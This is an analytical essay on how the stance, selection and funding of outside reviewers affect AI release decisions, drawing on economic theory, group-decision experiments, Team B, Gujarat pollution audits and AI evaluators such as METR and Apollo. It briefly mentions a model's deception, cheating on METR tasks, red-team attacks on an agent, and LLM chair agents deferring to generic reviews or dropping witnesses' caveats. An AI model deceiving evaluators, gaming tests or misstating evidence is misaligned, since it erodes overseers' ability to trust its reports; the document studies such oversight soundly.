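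For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an adversarial reviewer wants the developer to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is. If the developer believed exact figures, the reviewer would always add 0.1, and the developer would learn to subtract it, so exact figures would soon mean nothing. The reviewer can still credibly give a less detailed report of "low" for a risk below 0.3 or "high" for anything above it.

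The developer then acts on the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the true risk is 0.3, the reviewer wants the developer to act on 0.4, and both averages are equally far from 0.4. The reviewer prefers to report "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. A reviewer with a bias of 0.1 cannot credibly use more than two ranges, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more cannot credibly report anything about the risk.

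An agreeable reviewer who wants the developer to act on a lower figure has the same problem in reverse. So for soft evidence, a reviewer who shares the developer's interests is the most informative. The theory assumes a single exchange in which false claims carry no penalty. A reviewer who expects to assess the next model too, and whose mistakes may be discovered, has more reason to be accurate.

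Deciding whether to replace a biased reviewer is hard when a company has to trade honesty against expertise. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

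### How a reviewer becomes agreeable

A reviewer who starts with no wish to please the client may develop one because of how the client judges the work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants its workers to put effort into finding things out but can evaluate their work only subjectively. If a supervisor rewards reports that seem right, a worker who can guess the supervisor's opinion gains by moving the report towards it. The incentive to work harder therefore also makes the report less honest, and the firm may do better without incentive pay.

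The argument applies most directly to overall judgements of an AI model. A developer can't immediately find out whether a reviewer was right that a model is safe. If it invites back the reviewers whose conclusions were close to its own staff's, it will teach reviewers to agree with it. It may then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty, because under optimally designed contracts the worker makes the effort and also tells the truth. They prove that such contracts can exist in theory, but not that developers and reviewers use them.

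Hiring several reviewers who compete with one another may not help. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins) shows that competition itself can lead employees to agree too much with preconceived ideas.

### Failures the developer can reproduce

Hard evidence changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose every unsafe model has a failure that anyone can reproduce and no safe model has one. The adversarial reviewer finds it in 95% of unsafe models, the neutral reviewer in 80% and the agreeable one in 40%. The developer reruns every reported failure and ignores any it cannot reproduce, so there are no false alarms.

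| Reviewer stance | Chance of "unsafe" after a reproduced failure | Chance of "unsafe" after a clean report | Expected loss, L = 100 | Expected loss, L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 100% | 2.2% | 2 | 10 |
| Agreeable | 100% | 6.3% | 6 | 18 |

A reproduced failure is equally good evidence whether the reviewer who found it was adversarial, agreeable or neutral. OpenAI could confirm the UK institute's attacks on ChatGPT Agent without knowing whether the institute hoped to find any. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was harder to interpret because it depended partly on how much Apollo thought the model's deception mattered.

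Stance still affects how hard the reviewer looks, and therefore how much a clean report is worth. When failures are reproducible, an adversarial reviewer is the best choice at both values of L, because the developer can easily discard false alarms. This is a good argument for using adversarial reviewers as red teams and neutral reviewers for overall judgements, at least when L is moderate.

In practice, few findings can be fully verified, because people can reproduce a failure and still disagree about how much it matters. A reviewer can also report only the failures that support its view, and reproducing those will not reveal what the reviewer left out.

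### Disagreement as a reason to search

The decision model also takes each reviewer's skill as fixed, although a reviewer who works harder will usually find more. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but has a different opinion about the facts. The adviser decides how much effort to put into finding evidence, and can then reveal or hide any evidence found but can't fake it. The adviser and the decision maker know each other's opinions, and the decision maker can't pay for effort or results.

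When an adviser can choose how hard to look for evidence, the decision maker does better with one who disagrees at least a little. Such an adviser expects the evidence to move the decision maker towards the adviser's own view, and so has more to gain from finding it. If effort were fixed, an adviser who shared the decision maker's opinion would be best, because only that adviser would reveal everything.

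The mathematics is fairly simple. Let μ be the initial difference of opinion, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that both parties give to new evidence. After they have seen the same evidence, their remaining disagreement is

B = (1 − ρ)μ

If μ = 2 and ρ = 0.75, evidence reduces the disagreement from 2 to 0.5. Losses in this theory grow with the square of the error, so the adviser gains 2² − 0.5² = 3.75 from persuading the decision maker. The adviser also gains from knowing more about the truth, as a like-minded adviser would. If that gain is 2.25, disagreement raises the total benefit of finding evidence from 2.25 to 6.

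Disagreement also makes the reviewer more secretive. A reviewer who believes a model is more dangerous than the developer thinks will hide some moderately reassuring evidence. The reviewer will still reveal very reassuring evidence, because otherwise the developer would be more cautious than even the reviewer thinks right. The developer knows this, and so is suspicious when the reviewer reports finding nothing. Only hard evidence will overcome that suspicion, which gives the reviewer a second reason to search.

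When the reviewer and developer disagree only slightly, the reviewer's extra effort outweighs the loss from any evidence the reviewer hides. Che and Kartik do not show that more disagreement is always better, and their result is much weaker when the reviewer and developer have different goals. A reviewer who wants fewer releases whatever the facts doesn't expect evidence to change the developer's mind, so has less reason to look for it. This preference does increase effort if the reviewer also believes that the evidence will support it.

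If the developer let the reviewer make the final decision, the reviewer would have no one to persuade and might search less. If evidence is very precise, ρ is close to 1 and almost no disagreement remains after both have seen it. This is another reason why stance matters less for a failure anyone can reproduce.

With L = 100, the adversarial reviewer does worse than the neutral one in the first calculation because it warns about half of all safe models. If extra effort let it reduce that rate to below about 28% while still catching 95% of unsafe models, it would do better. We can't tell from theory whether real critics work that much harder.

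Disagreement can also stop people from investigating. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2024) finds that a researcher who expects the decision maker to overreact to new information chooses to learn nothing. A reviewer who thinks a company will cancel a useful model over one bad result may likewise avoid the test that could produce that result.

### Separate reviewers for and against release

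Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, offer a different argument for partisan reviewers, explaining why an organisation might assign a separate person to argue each side, as courts do. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the idea in *Sequential Advocacy*, the organisation can see its final decision but can't easily verify how hard anyone searched for evidence, so it has to base rewards on the decision. A person who searches both sides may then find evidence that cancels out, which is rewarded no better than finding nothing.

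Suppose a developer plans to release a model with limits. It would withhold the model if a reviewer found evidence of danger, and remove the limits if the reviewer found evidence that they were unnecessary. If the reviewer found both or neither, the developer would keep its plan. Searching for each kind of evidence takes the reviewer 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

A single reviewer who earns a reward only when the plan changes has a 40% chance of earning it by searching one side. Searching both sides raises that chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). To make the second search worthwhile, the developer would have to offer a reward of at least 12.5, and would pay 6 on average for 2 units of effort. If the developer instead uses two advocates, each rewarded only if their own side wins, each has a 24% chance of earning the reward. A reward of about 4.2 is then enough for each advocate,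 and the developer pays 2 in total on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would get a single reviewer to search both sides.

*Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes the drawbacks of using opposing advocates. They may suppress useful evidence, distort it, or spend too much effort on the same questions. They may also have no reason to look for evidence if the decision maker needs several pieces of it together. For example, a developer might change its plan only if evidence about the model's abilities and evidence about its safeguards pointed the same way. If it assigned one topic to a critic and the other to a supporter, neither could win without help from the opponent, so neither would have a reason to search.

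Beniers and colleagues show that when evidence can arrive in stages, it is cheaper to let one advocate finish before the other starts, because the developer can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first one found. But the decision then takes longer, or each advocate gets less time to search. Taking turns would be hard to arrange in a review that lasts only a few days.

AI release decisions differ from Dewatripont and Tirole's theory in two ways. First, the AEF-1 standard forbids the kind of reward the theory relies on, though a reviewer might still gain a reputation from stopping a dangerous release, which could act as a weaker reward. Second, the developer is both judge and interested party. Its staff already have strong reasons to collect evidence for release, so an outside critic supplies the case against it, which is more likely to be missing. But the critic has to make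 that case to a developer that wants to sell the model.

### When the developer misjudges the reviewer

Most of these results assume that the developer knows the reviewer's stance. If the developer is wrong about that stance, a review can be worse than no review. The table again uses the first decision model, in which warnings are unverifiable.

| What the developer believes | What the reviewer is | L | Expected loss | Expected loss if the developer knew |
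|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is neutral or adversarial | Agreeable | 500 | 30.36 | 18 |
| The reviewer is agreeable | Adversarial | 500 | 18 | 11.5 |
| The reviewer warns about 95% of unsafe models and 55% of safe ones | Neutral | 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

Mistaking an agreeable reviewer for a tougher one is the error that causes the largest loss. The developer releases the model after a clean report, even though 60% of unsafe models would also get one. Without any review, it would have held the model back and lost only 18. If the reviewer always approved, the expected loss would rise to 50.

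A developer that mistakes a neutral reviewer for an extreme critic makes the opposite error. It ignores every warning, releases the model and gets no benefit from the review. This error could be common, because staff who dislike a finding may be tempted to call the reviewer biased.

Using reviewers with opposing interests offers some protection against withheld evidence. Beniers and colleagues describe work by Milgrom and Roberts on people who can hide evidence but not falsify it. A sophisticated decision maker understands each person's motives and can draw conclusions from their silence. An unsophisticated one learns only what people choose to reveal, and benefits from hearing people with conflicting interests because any given fact is then more likely to be revealed by at least one of them. Reviewers with different stances are therefore most useful to a developer that is bad at judging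 what those stances are.

A developer can also learn from a reviewer's record. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner consults the same biased adviser repeatedly and learns how accurate the advice is, which gives the adviser less reason to distort it. Under the rates in the decision model, an agreeable reviewer has a 55% chance of giving ten clean reports in a row, compared with about 5% for a neutral reviewer and almost zero for an adversarial one. The developer could therefore learn a good deal about a reviewer's stance from ten reviews, but much less about the reviewer's accuracy, because on average only one of the ten models would be unsafe.

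## What do experiments show about a reviewer's stance?

No published experiment appears to have varied a reviewer's stance in a real or simulated AI release decision. The closest evidence comes from psychologists and management researchers, who for decades have assigned people to argue against a group's plan and recorded what the group decides. There is also a 2026 experiment in which AI agents weighed conflicting reviews of scientific papers.

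Advice on a reviewer's stance is easier to find than experiments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, recommends that reviewers set out to prove the system unsafe to deploy and do their best to break the argument. This is the adversarial stance, but nobody compared it with a different stance.

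### Critics who object on request

A group assigns a devil's advocate to attack its plan, whatever that person believes. In dialectical inquiry, people debate the plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Researchers usually compare these two methods with consensus, in which members talk until they agree.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared consensus with two conflict methods, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. The conflict methods led to better ratings than consensus but left members less satisfied. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers. Again the conflict groups made significantly better decisions, with no difference between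 the two conflict methods. Members of these groups reconsidered their own assumptions more but accepted the group's decision less readily. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time.

One explanation is that groups that aim for agreement waste what their members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that conflict groups, unlike consensus groups, produced better recommendations than their own members did on average.

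Other comparisons mostly favour having a devil's advocate over having no critic. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found devil's advocacy more effective than expert advice that nobody challenged. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and made better choices. Roberto (2012) described a study he ran with two colleagues, in which groups solving a fictional murder did much better when one member had the job of questioning assumptions.

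It is less clear whether a devil's advocate is better than a full debate. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task, and those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, reused the 1986 design with a business game and got different results. Dialectical inquiry led groups to invest the most in factories and research, though investing more doesn't necessarily mean making a better decision. People were also more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus. The study had only four student groups and two groups of managers for each method.

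A language model can also play the critic. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help, and in 52 of the 92 groups with an AI facilitator that did not know the answer. The facilitator played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so the results don't show how much the criticism contributed.

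These results suggest that instructing a red team to object is better than instructing it to reach agreement, but they don't show that more disagreement is always better. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.01 between teams' disagreement about their tasks and their performance. That figure is hard to interpret because teams that are already failing may argue more, but it is a good reason to separate planned criticism from general quarrelling. The lower acceptance in conflict groups could also matter to a developer, whose staff have to carry out any repair or delay the company decides on.

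### Sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether pretending to disagree works as well as actually disagreeing. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which each participant discussed a compensation claim with partners whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Two partners agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some versions, another partner argued for a high payment, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

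Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held. A further experiment, published in 2001, measured the number and quality of people's solutions. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion participants did not know, one they knew agreed with the assigned position, and one they knew disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three.

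Surprisingly, people apparently discounted an advocate's argument because the role had been assigned, even when they knew the advocate believed the position. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A real dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

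Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found that real disagreement reduced groups' bias towards information supporting their preferred option more than devil's advocacy did. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, in others they disagreed, and some of the groups used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced the bias partly by affecting members' confidence.

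That experiment measured which information people looked for, so it doesn't establish that they decided better. A later one did measure decisions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates. They found that groups whose members had disagreed beforehand chose better than groups that had agreed on a poor candidate.

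Roberto's result is consistent with Nemeth's. Roberto compared groups that had an assigned critic with groups that had none, while Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones. An assigned critic is probably better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

If a red team delivers an attack that the developer can rerun, it hardly matters whether the attackers believed the safeguards were weak, as the decision model also implied. But if it delivers an opinion that the model is not ready, the developer's staff may dismiss that opinion as something the team had to say. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 was closer to sincere dissent, since Anthropic had hired Apollo to find blind spots and had not, as far as is publicly known, asked it to oppose the release. A developer that wants its staff to take such judgements seriously should therefore look for reviewers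 who have real doubts, and let them say when they have none.

### Team B

A Cold War case suggests how sincere critics can still be wrong. In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to President Ford believed that US intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It pressed for a "competitive analysis", and in 1976 George Bush, the new Director of Central Intelligence, agreed. Three panels of outside experts, known as Team B, examined the data available to the government's analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), one panel studied low-altitude air defences, another missile accuracy, and the third, under the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, Soviet policy and objectives.

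The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that the technical panels made a constructive contribution, with real give-and-take between the two sides. But it judged that the advisory board and the director had set up the objectives panel so narrowly that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". That panel represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

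The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. In a separate opinion, Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He thought it had stifled more balanced views.

The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right, but later critics did. *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, concludes that Team B was wrong in almost every way possible. It cites a study of Soviet records by the researcher Pavel Podvig, which attributed the military build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet defence industry and a lack of control over it. That finding undermines the picture of a deliberate Soviet drive for superiority, but Podvig also cautioned that the Soviet programmes were not benign, so the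 post's verdict goes further than the passage it quotes.

Team B still has defenders. *From the Archives 5.1* (2025), from the American defence think tank NIPP, credits it with exposing bad habits in the CIA's analysis, including assuming that an adversary thinks as you do (mirror-imaging) and judging each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. NIPP believes some of these habits still harm US security.

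This is a better defence of Team B's criticisms than of its estimates. Both sides may be partly right, because a critic can correctly identify bad reasoning and still reach an exaggerated conclusion. The Senate committee wanted more outside criticism, but from panels with a broader range of views.

The members of the objectives panel seem to have sincerely disagreed with the official estimate, but they disagreed little among themselves. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes a complaint that they had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". A developer that recruits a red team entirely from people alarmed about one danger could likewise get useful attacks but a largely predictable overall judgement. This is only one case, though, and both politics and the critics' stance affected it.

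### AI agents that weigh reviews

A decision maker also has to weigh reviewers against each other, and may simply count how many are on each side. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models acting as the chairs of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One agent, the area chair, read a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and recommended acceptance or rejection. Another, the program chair, read the same documents and the recommendation, and made the final decision.

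The experiment used 118 real submissions, of which the conference had accepted 58 and rejected 60. The researchers replaced the reviews with artificial ones that were either specific, discussing what was in the paper, or generic, relying on stock phrases. In the control version, three specific reviews supported the conference's real decision and one generic review opposed it. In the reversed version, three generic reviews opposed the real decision and one specific review supported it. The paper and the authors' reply were the same in both versions.

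Eight models made these decisions under ordinary instructions and again with their duties spelled out. For example, the researchers told the program chair to decide independently and to overrule a recommendation based only on a vote count. The table gives the average results.

| What the agents read | What the figure measures | Ordinary instructions | Duties spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specific reviews for the real decision, one generic against | Decisions that followed the majority | 99% | 91% |
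| Three generic reviews against the real decision, one specific for it | Decisions that followed the majority | 48% | 28% |
| The paper alone | Decisions that differed from the real one | 31% | 34% |

The last row matters because an agent may disagree with the conference for its own reasons. With ordinary instructions, agents went against the real decision in 31% of cases when they saw only the paper and in 48% when three generic reviews favored the opposite decision, so the reviews added 17 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the reviews, 441 decisions moved from the real outcome to the reviews' new majority, and none moved the other way.

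The generic majority's influence came mostly from the text of its reviews. When the researchers deleted every numerical score, agents followed that majority only 3 percentage points less often. Agents did notice quality, since they tended to favour the specific reviews when two of them faced two generic ones. But a large enough generic majority could outweigh quality. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed a generic majority of two to one in 28% of cases and a majority of four to one in 62%.

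Critical and favourable majorities had similar effects on average. Agents followed generic criticism of an accepted paper half the time and generic praise of a rejected one 46% of the time. Individual models were less balanced. Across both sets of instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna followed 72% of the critical majorities and 15% of the favourable ones, while GLM-5.3 followed 42% and 62%. Some of this difference may be due to how strictly each model judges papers in general. A developer that used an AI agent to weigh its reviewers' reports would need to know whether criticism or praise sways that agent more.

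The models also differed widely in how easily the reviews swayed them. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5 followed the generic majority in 20% of cases, no more often than it would have reached the same decision from the paper alone. GLM-5.3 followed it in 71% of cases, 47 percentage points more often than it would have reached that decision from the paper alone.

Spelling out the duties removed the excess on average. The agents still sided with the generic majority in 28% of cases, but that was 6 percentage points lower than if they had read only the paper, so most of those decisions need not reflect deference to the reviews. The instruction also made agents less willing to follow the specific reviews in the control version. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of following them fell from 97% to 83%. It is unknown whether those decisions were worse, because the conference's own decision is only a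 reference point and may have been mistaken.

The program chair agent added very little. It agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 reversed cases under ordinary instructions, and in 891 of 939 even when the researchers told it to be independent. A company may gain equally little from a second layer of approval if the second approvers read the same documents and start from the first layer's recommendation, although human executives may behave differently from these agents.

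Xie and colleagues gave the same models two other jobs. As judges, the models received a correct case record and a lawyer's argument containing one false procedural fact, which they repeated as true in only 2.9% of rulings. However, they may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record. As chairs of parliamentary inquiries, they summarised evidence from witnesses who had attached two limitations to each main claim. With ordinary instructions, they dropped both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited, compared with 33% when the researchers spelled out their duties. These percentages are rough because human annotators disagreed widely about when a limitation had been lost. Even so, a reviewer with only three days should be wary of letting an AI agent summarise the report.

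The conference experiment varied what reviewers recommended and how specific they were, but not their motives, and no reviewer tried to persuade the chairs after seeing their reply. So it is better evidence about how an AI decision maker handles conflicting reviews than about which stance a reviewer should take.

### From the laboratory to a release decision

Most of the human experiments score the overall quality of a decision or plan. They do not report how often a critic objects to good options and how often to bad ones, and a developer would need both rates for the decision model. A devil's advocate could improve business plans on average and still object to too many safe AI models or too few dangerous ones.

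The murder mystery and the hiring problems also have a correct answer that the group can find by combining what its members know. Questions in a release review can sometimes be answered this way. METR's question about pressure on Claude's chain of thought led Anthropic to look again at its own training, and it found evidence that its first answer might be wrong. But it may be that nobody knows how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, and a group can't discover that through better discussion. It needs new tests, so a red team that attacks the model can contribute more than a devil's advocate who argues from existing evidence.

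Commercial pressure is the largest difference between these experiments and a release decision. A company that accepts an objection may lose months of revenue or fall behind a rival. The students lost nothing by accepting an objection to a business case, and the AI chairs had nothing to gain from accepting a paper. Pressure to release may make a company's staff more united before the review begins. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues would expect a united group to search for evidence in a biased way, so a critic would have more to correct. The pressure also gives staff a stronger motive to dismiss the critic. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

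*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior's objections as if they were its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe. The experiment measured people's experience, not the quality of their decisions. If the results carry over to AI companies, an outside critic could make speaking up easier for employees with doubts, such as the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. The critic should take more care when repeating what those employees say in private.

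Finally, the devil's advocate in these experiments is usually a group member who takes part until the group decides, whereas many outside reviewers of AI models work for a few days, send a report and hear the decision later. The UK institute's roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI were closer to the experiments, because the institute could see how the company responded and attack again. The managers in the 1989 study got better results as they gained experience with the methods, so a developer might learn to use criticism better if it involved critics in every release, not only the most worrying ones.

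## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

A developer that works with the same outside reviewers on every release may learn to use their criticism better, but the reviewers may also come to depend on the developer. Developers usually choose their own reviewers and decide what those reviewers can see. A developer can then influence a report without asking for anything, because the reviewers already know what it would like to read.

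A fee is the most obvious influence on a reviewer, but a fixed fee that the developer owes whatever the result gives little reason to soften the current report. The hope of another contract is a stronger reason. Free computing power works much like a fee for a nonprofit that could not otherwise afford large tests. Even a reviewer that takes no money needs the developer's permission to test future models before release. Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the developer, or have friends there whom a harsh report would embarrass. A rule against payment leaves most of these influences in place.

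### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

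To prevent dishonest audits, the system required audit teams to renew certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The regulator still considered the reports useless for enforcement. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the usual system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

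The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
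- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers calculated an auditor's error for each pollutant as

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different pollutants on the same scale, so the researchers could average the errors into one score. Auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

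Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the usual system, where auditors had not been told to expect this. For fine particles in the air, these auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious.

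The table gives results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the study's estimates. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings above the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings above the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
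| Chance that a "compliant" reading was false | 34% | 8% |

False reports of compliance fell from about 29% of all readings to about 5%. Auditors under the old system missed violations about as often as the decision model's agreeable reviewer missed unsafe AI models (60%). Under the new system, auditors missed violations somewhat less often than the neutral reviewer missed unsafe models (20%).

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

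The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because an honest report was most likely to bring severe action against them. The regulator took its most severe actions in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

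The emissions estimate is less robust than the one for false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the usual system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the results can't be credited to any one of them. Each change probably depended on the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could have bribed the auditor it was assigned. Even with checks, auditors would still have won business by being known as lenient if they had not been assigned at random. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers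 did not randomise it separately.

Two of the four changes, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses, would be hard to copy in AI because they need a quantity that a second team can measure with nearly the same result. That may work for a test of biological knowledge, but METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. A judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer would be even harder to score. Random assignment and central payment don't have this problem, because they work even if nobody knows the right answer.

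The plants also had a simpler reason than AI developers do to want a lenient review. Their audits went to a regulator that could punish them, so a flattering report was worth paying for. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want the truth for itself, and a flattering report helps it mainly when it wants to reassure customers, investors or the government. The same review often has to serve both purposes.

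### Credit ratings and accounting

Credit ratings provide a more direct comparison of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Some charge the borrower, and others charge the investors who use the ratings. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

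The gap between the agencies' ratings grew with the business at stake, which a difference in methods would not by itself explain. But this was not an experiment, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

The conflict can exist inside one agency too. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied an agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of debt). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. So it may matter which part of a reviewer's organisation writes the report, as well as who pays for it.

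Regulators have mostly tried to limit such conflicts while leaving the client to hire its own reviewer. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which clients would pay rating agencies upfront. This makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee if it dislikes the rating, but the client can still hire a different agency next time. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require it.

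Bias can also be unconscious. Bazerman, Loewenstein and colleagues argued in articles from 1997 and 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. An auditor could so approve doubtful accounts while sincerely believing they were sound.

The Gujarat experiment only partly tests this idea. Better incentives made the same firms report more truthfully, so their ties to clients did not make honesty impossible. But much of the false reporting there looks deliberate. Paying people to take real readings may do little to stop them from unknowingly interpreting ambiguous evidence in a client's favour, and AI reviewers often have to interpret such evidence.

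### Conflicts of interest among AI reviewers

METR is fairly open about its conflicts of interest. According to its website, it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, developers give it a lot of free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this help, METR would lose support for its other work as well as the ability to test that developer's models.

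The free credits a developer gives a reviewer can be worth a lot of money. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen its credentials for a developer's models and, in three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. That figure doesn't show how much METR needs for an evaluation, but few nonprofits could easily replace support on that scale.

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

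None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its criticism of Anthropic's employee survey is some evidence that it can be blunt. But nobody knows what a reviewer without those ties would have written about the same model. When the ties are disclosed, readers can allow for a possible bias, but they still can't tell how large it is.

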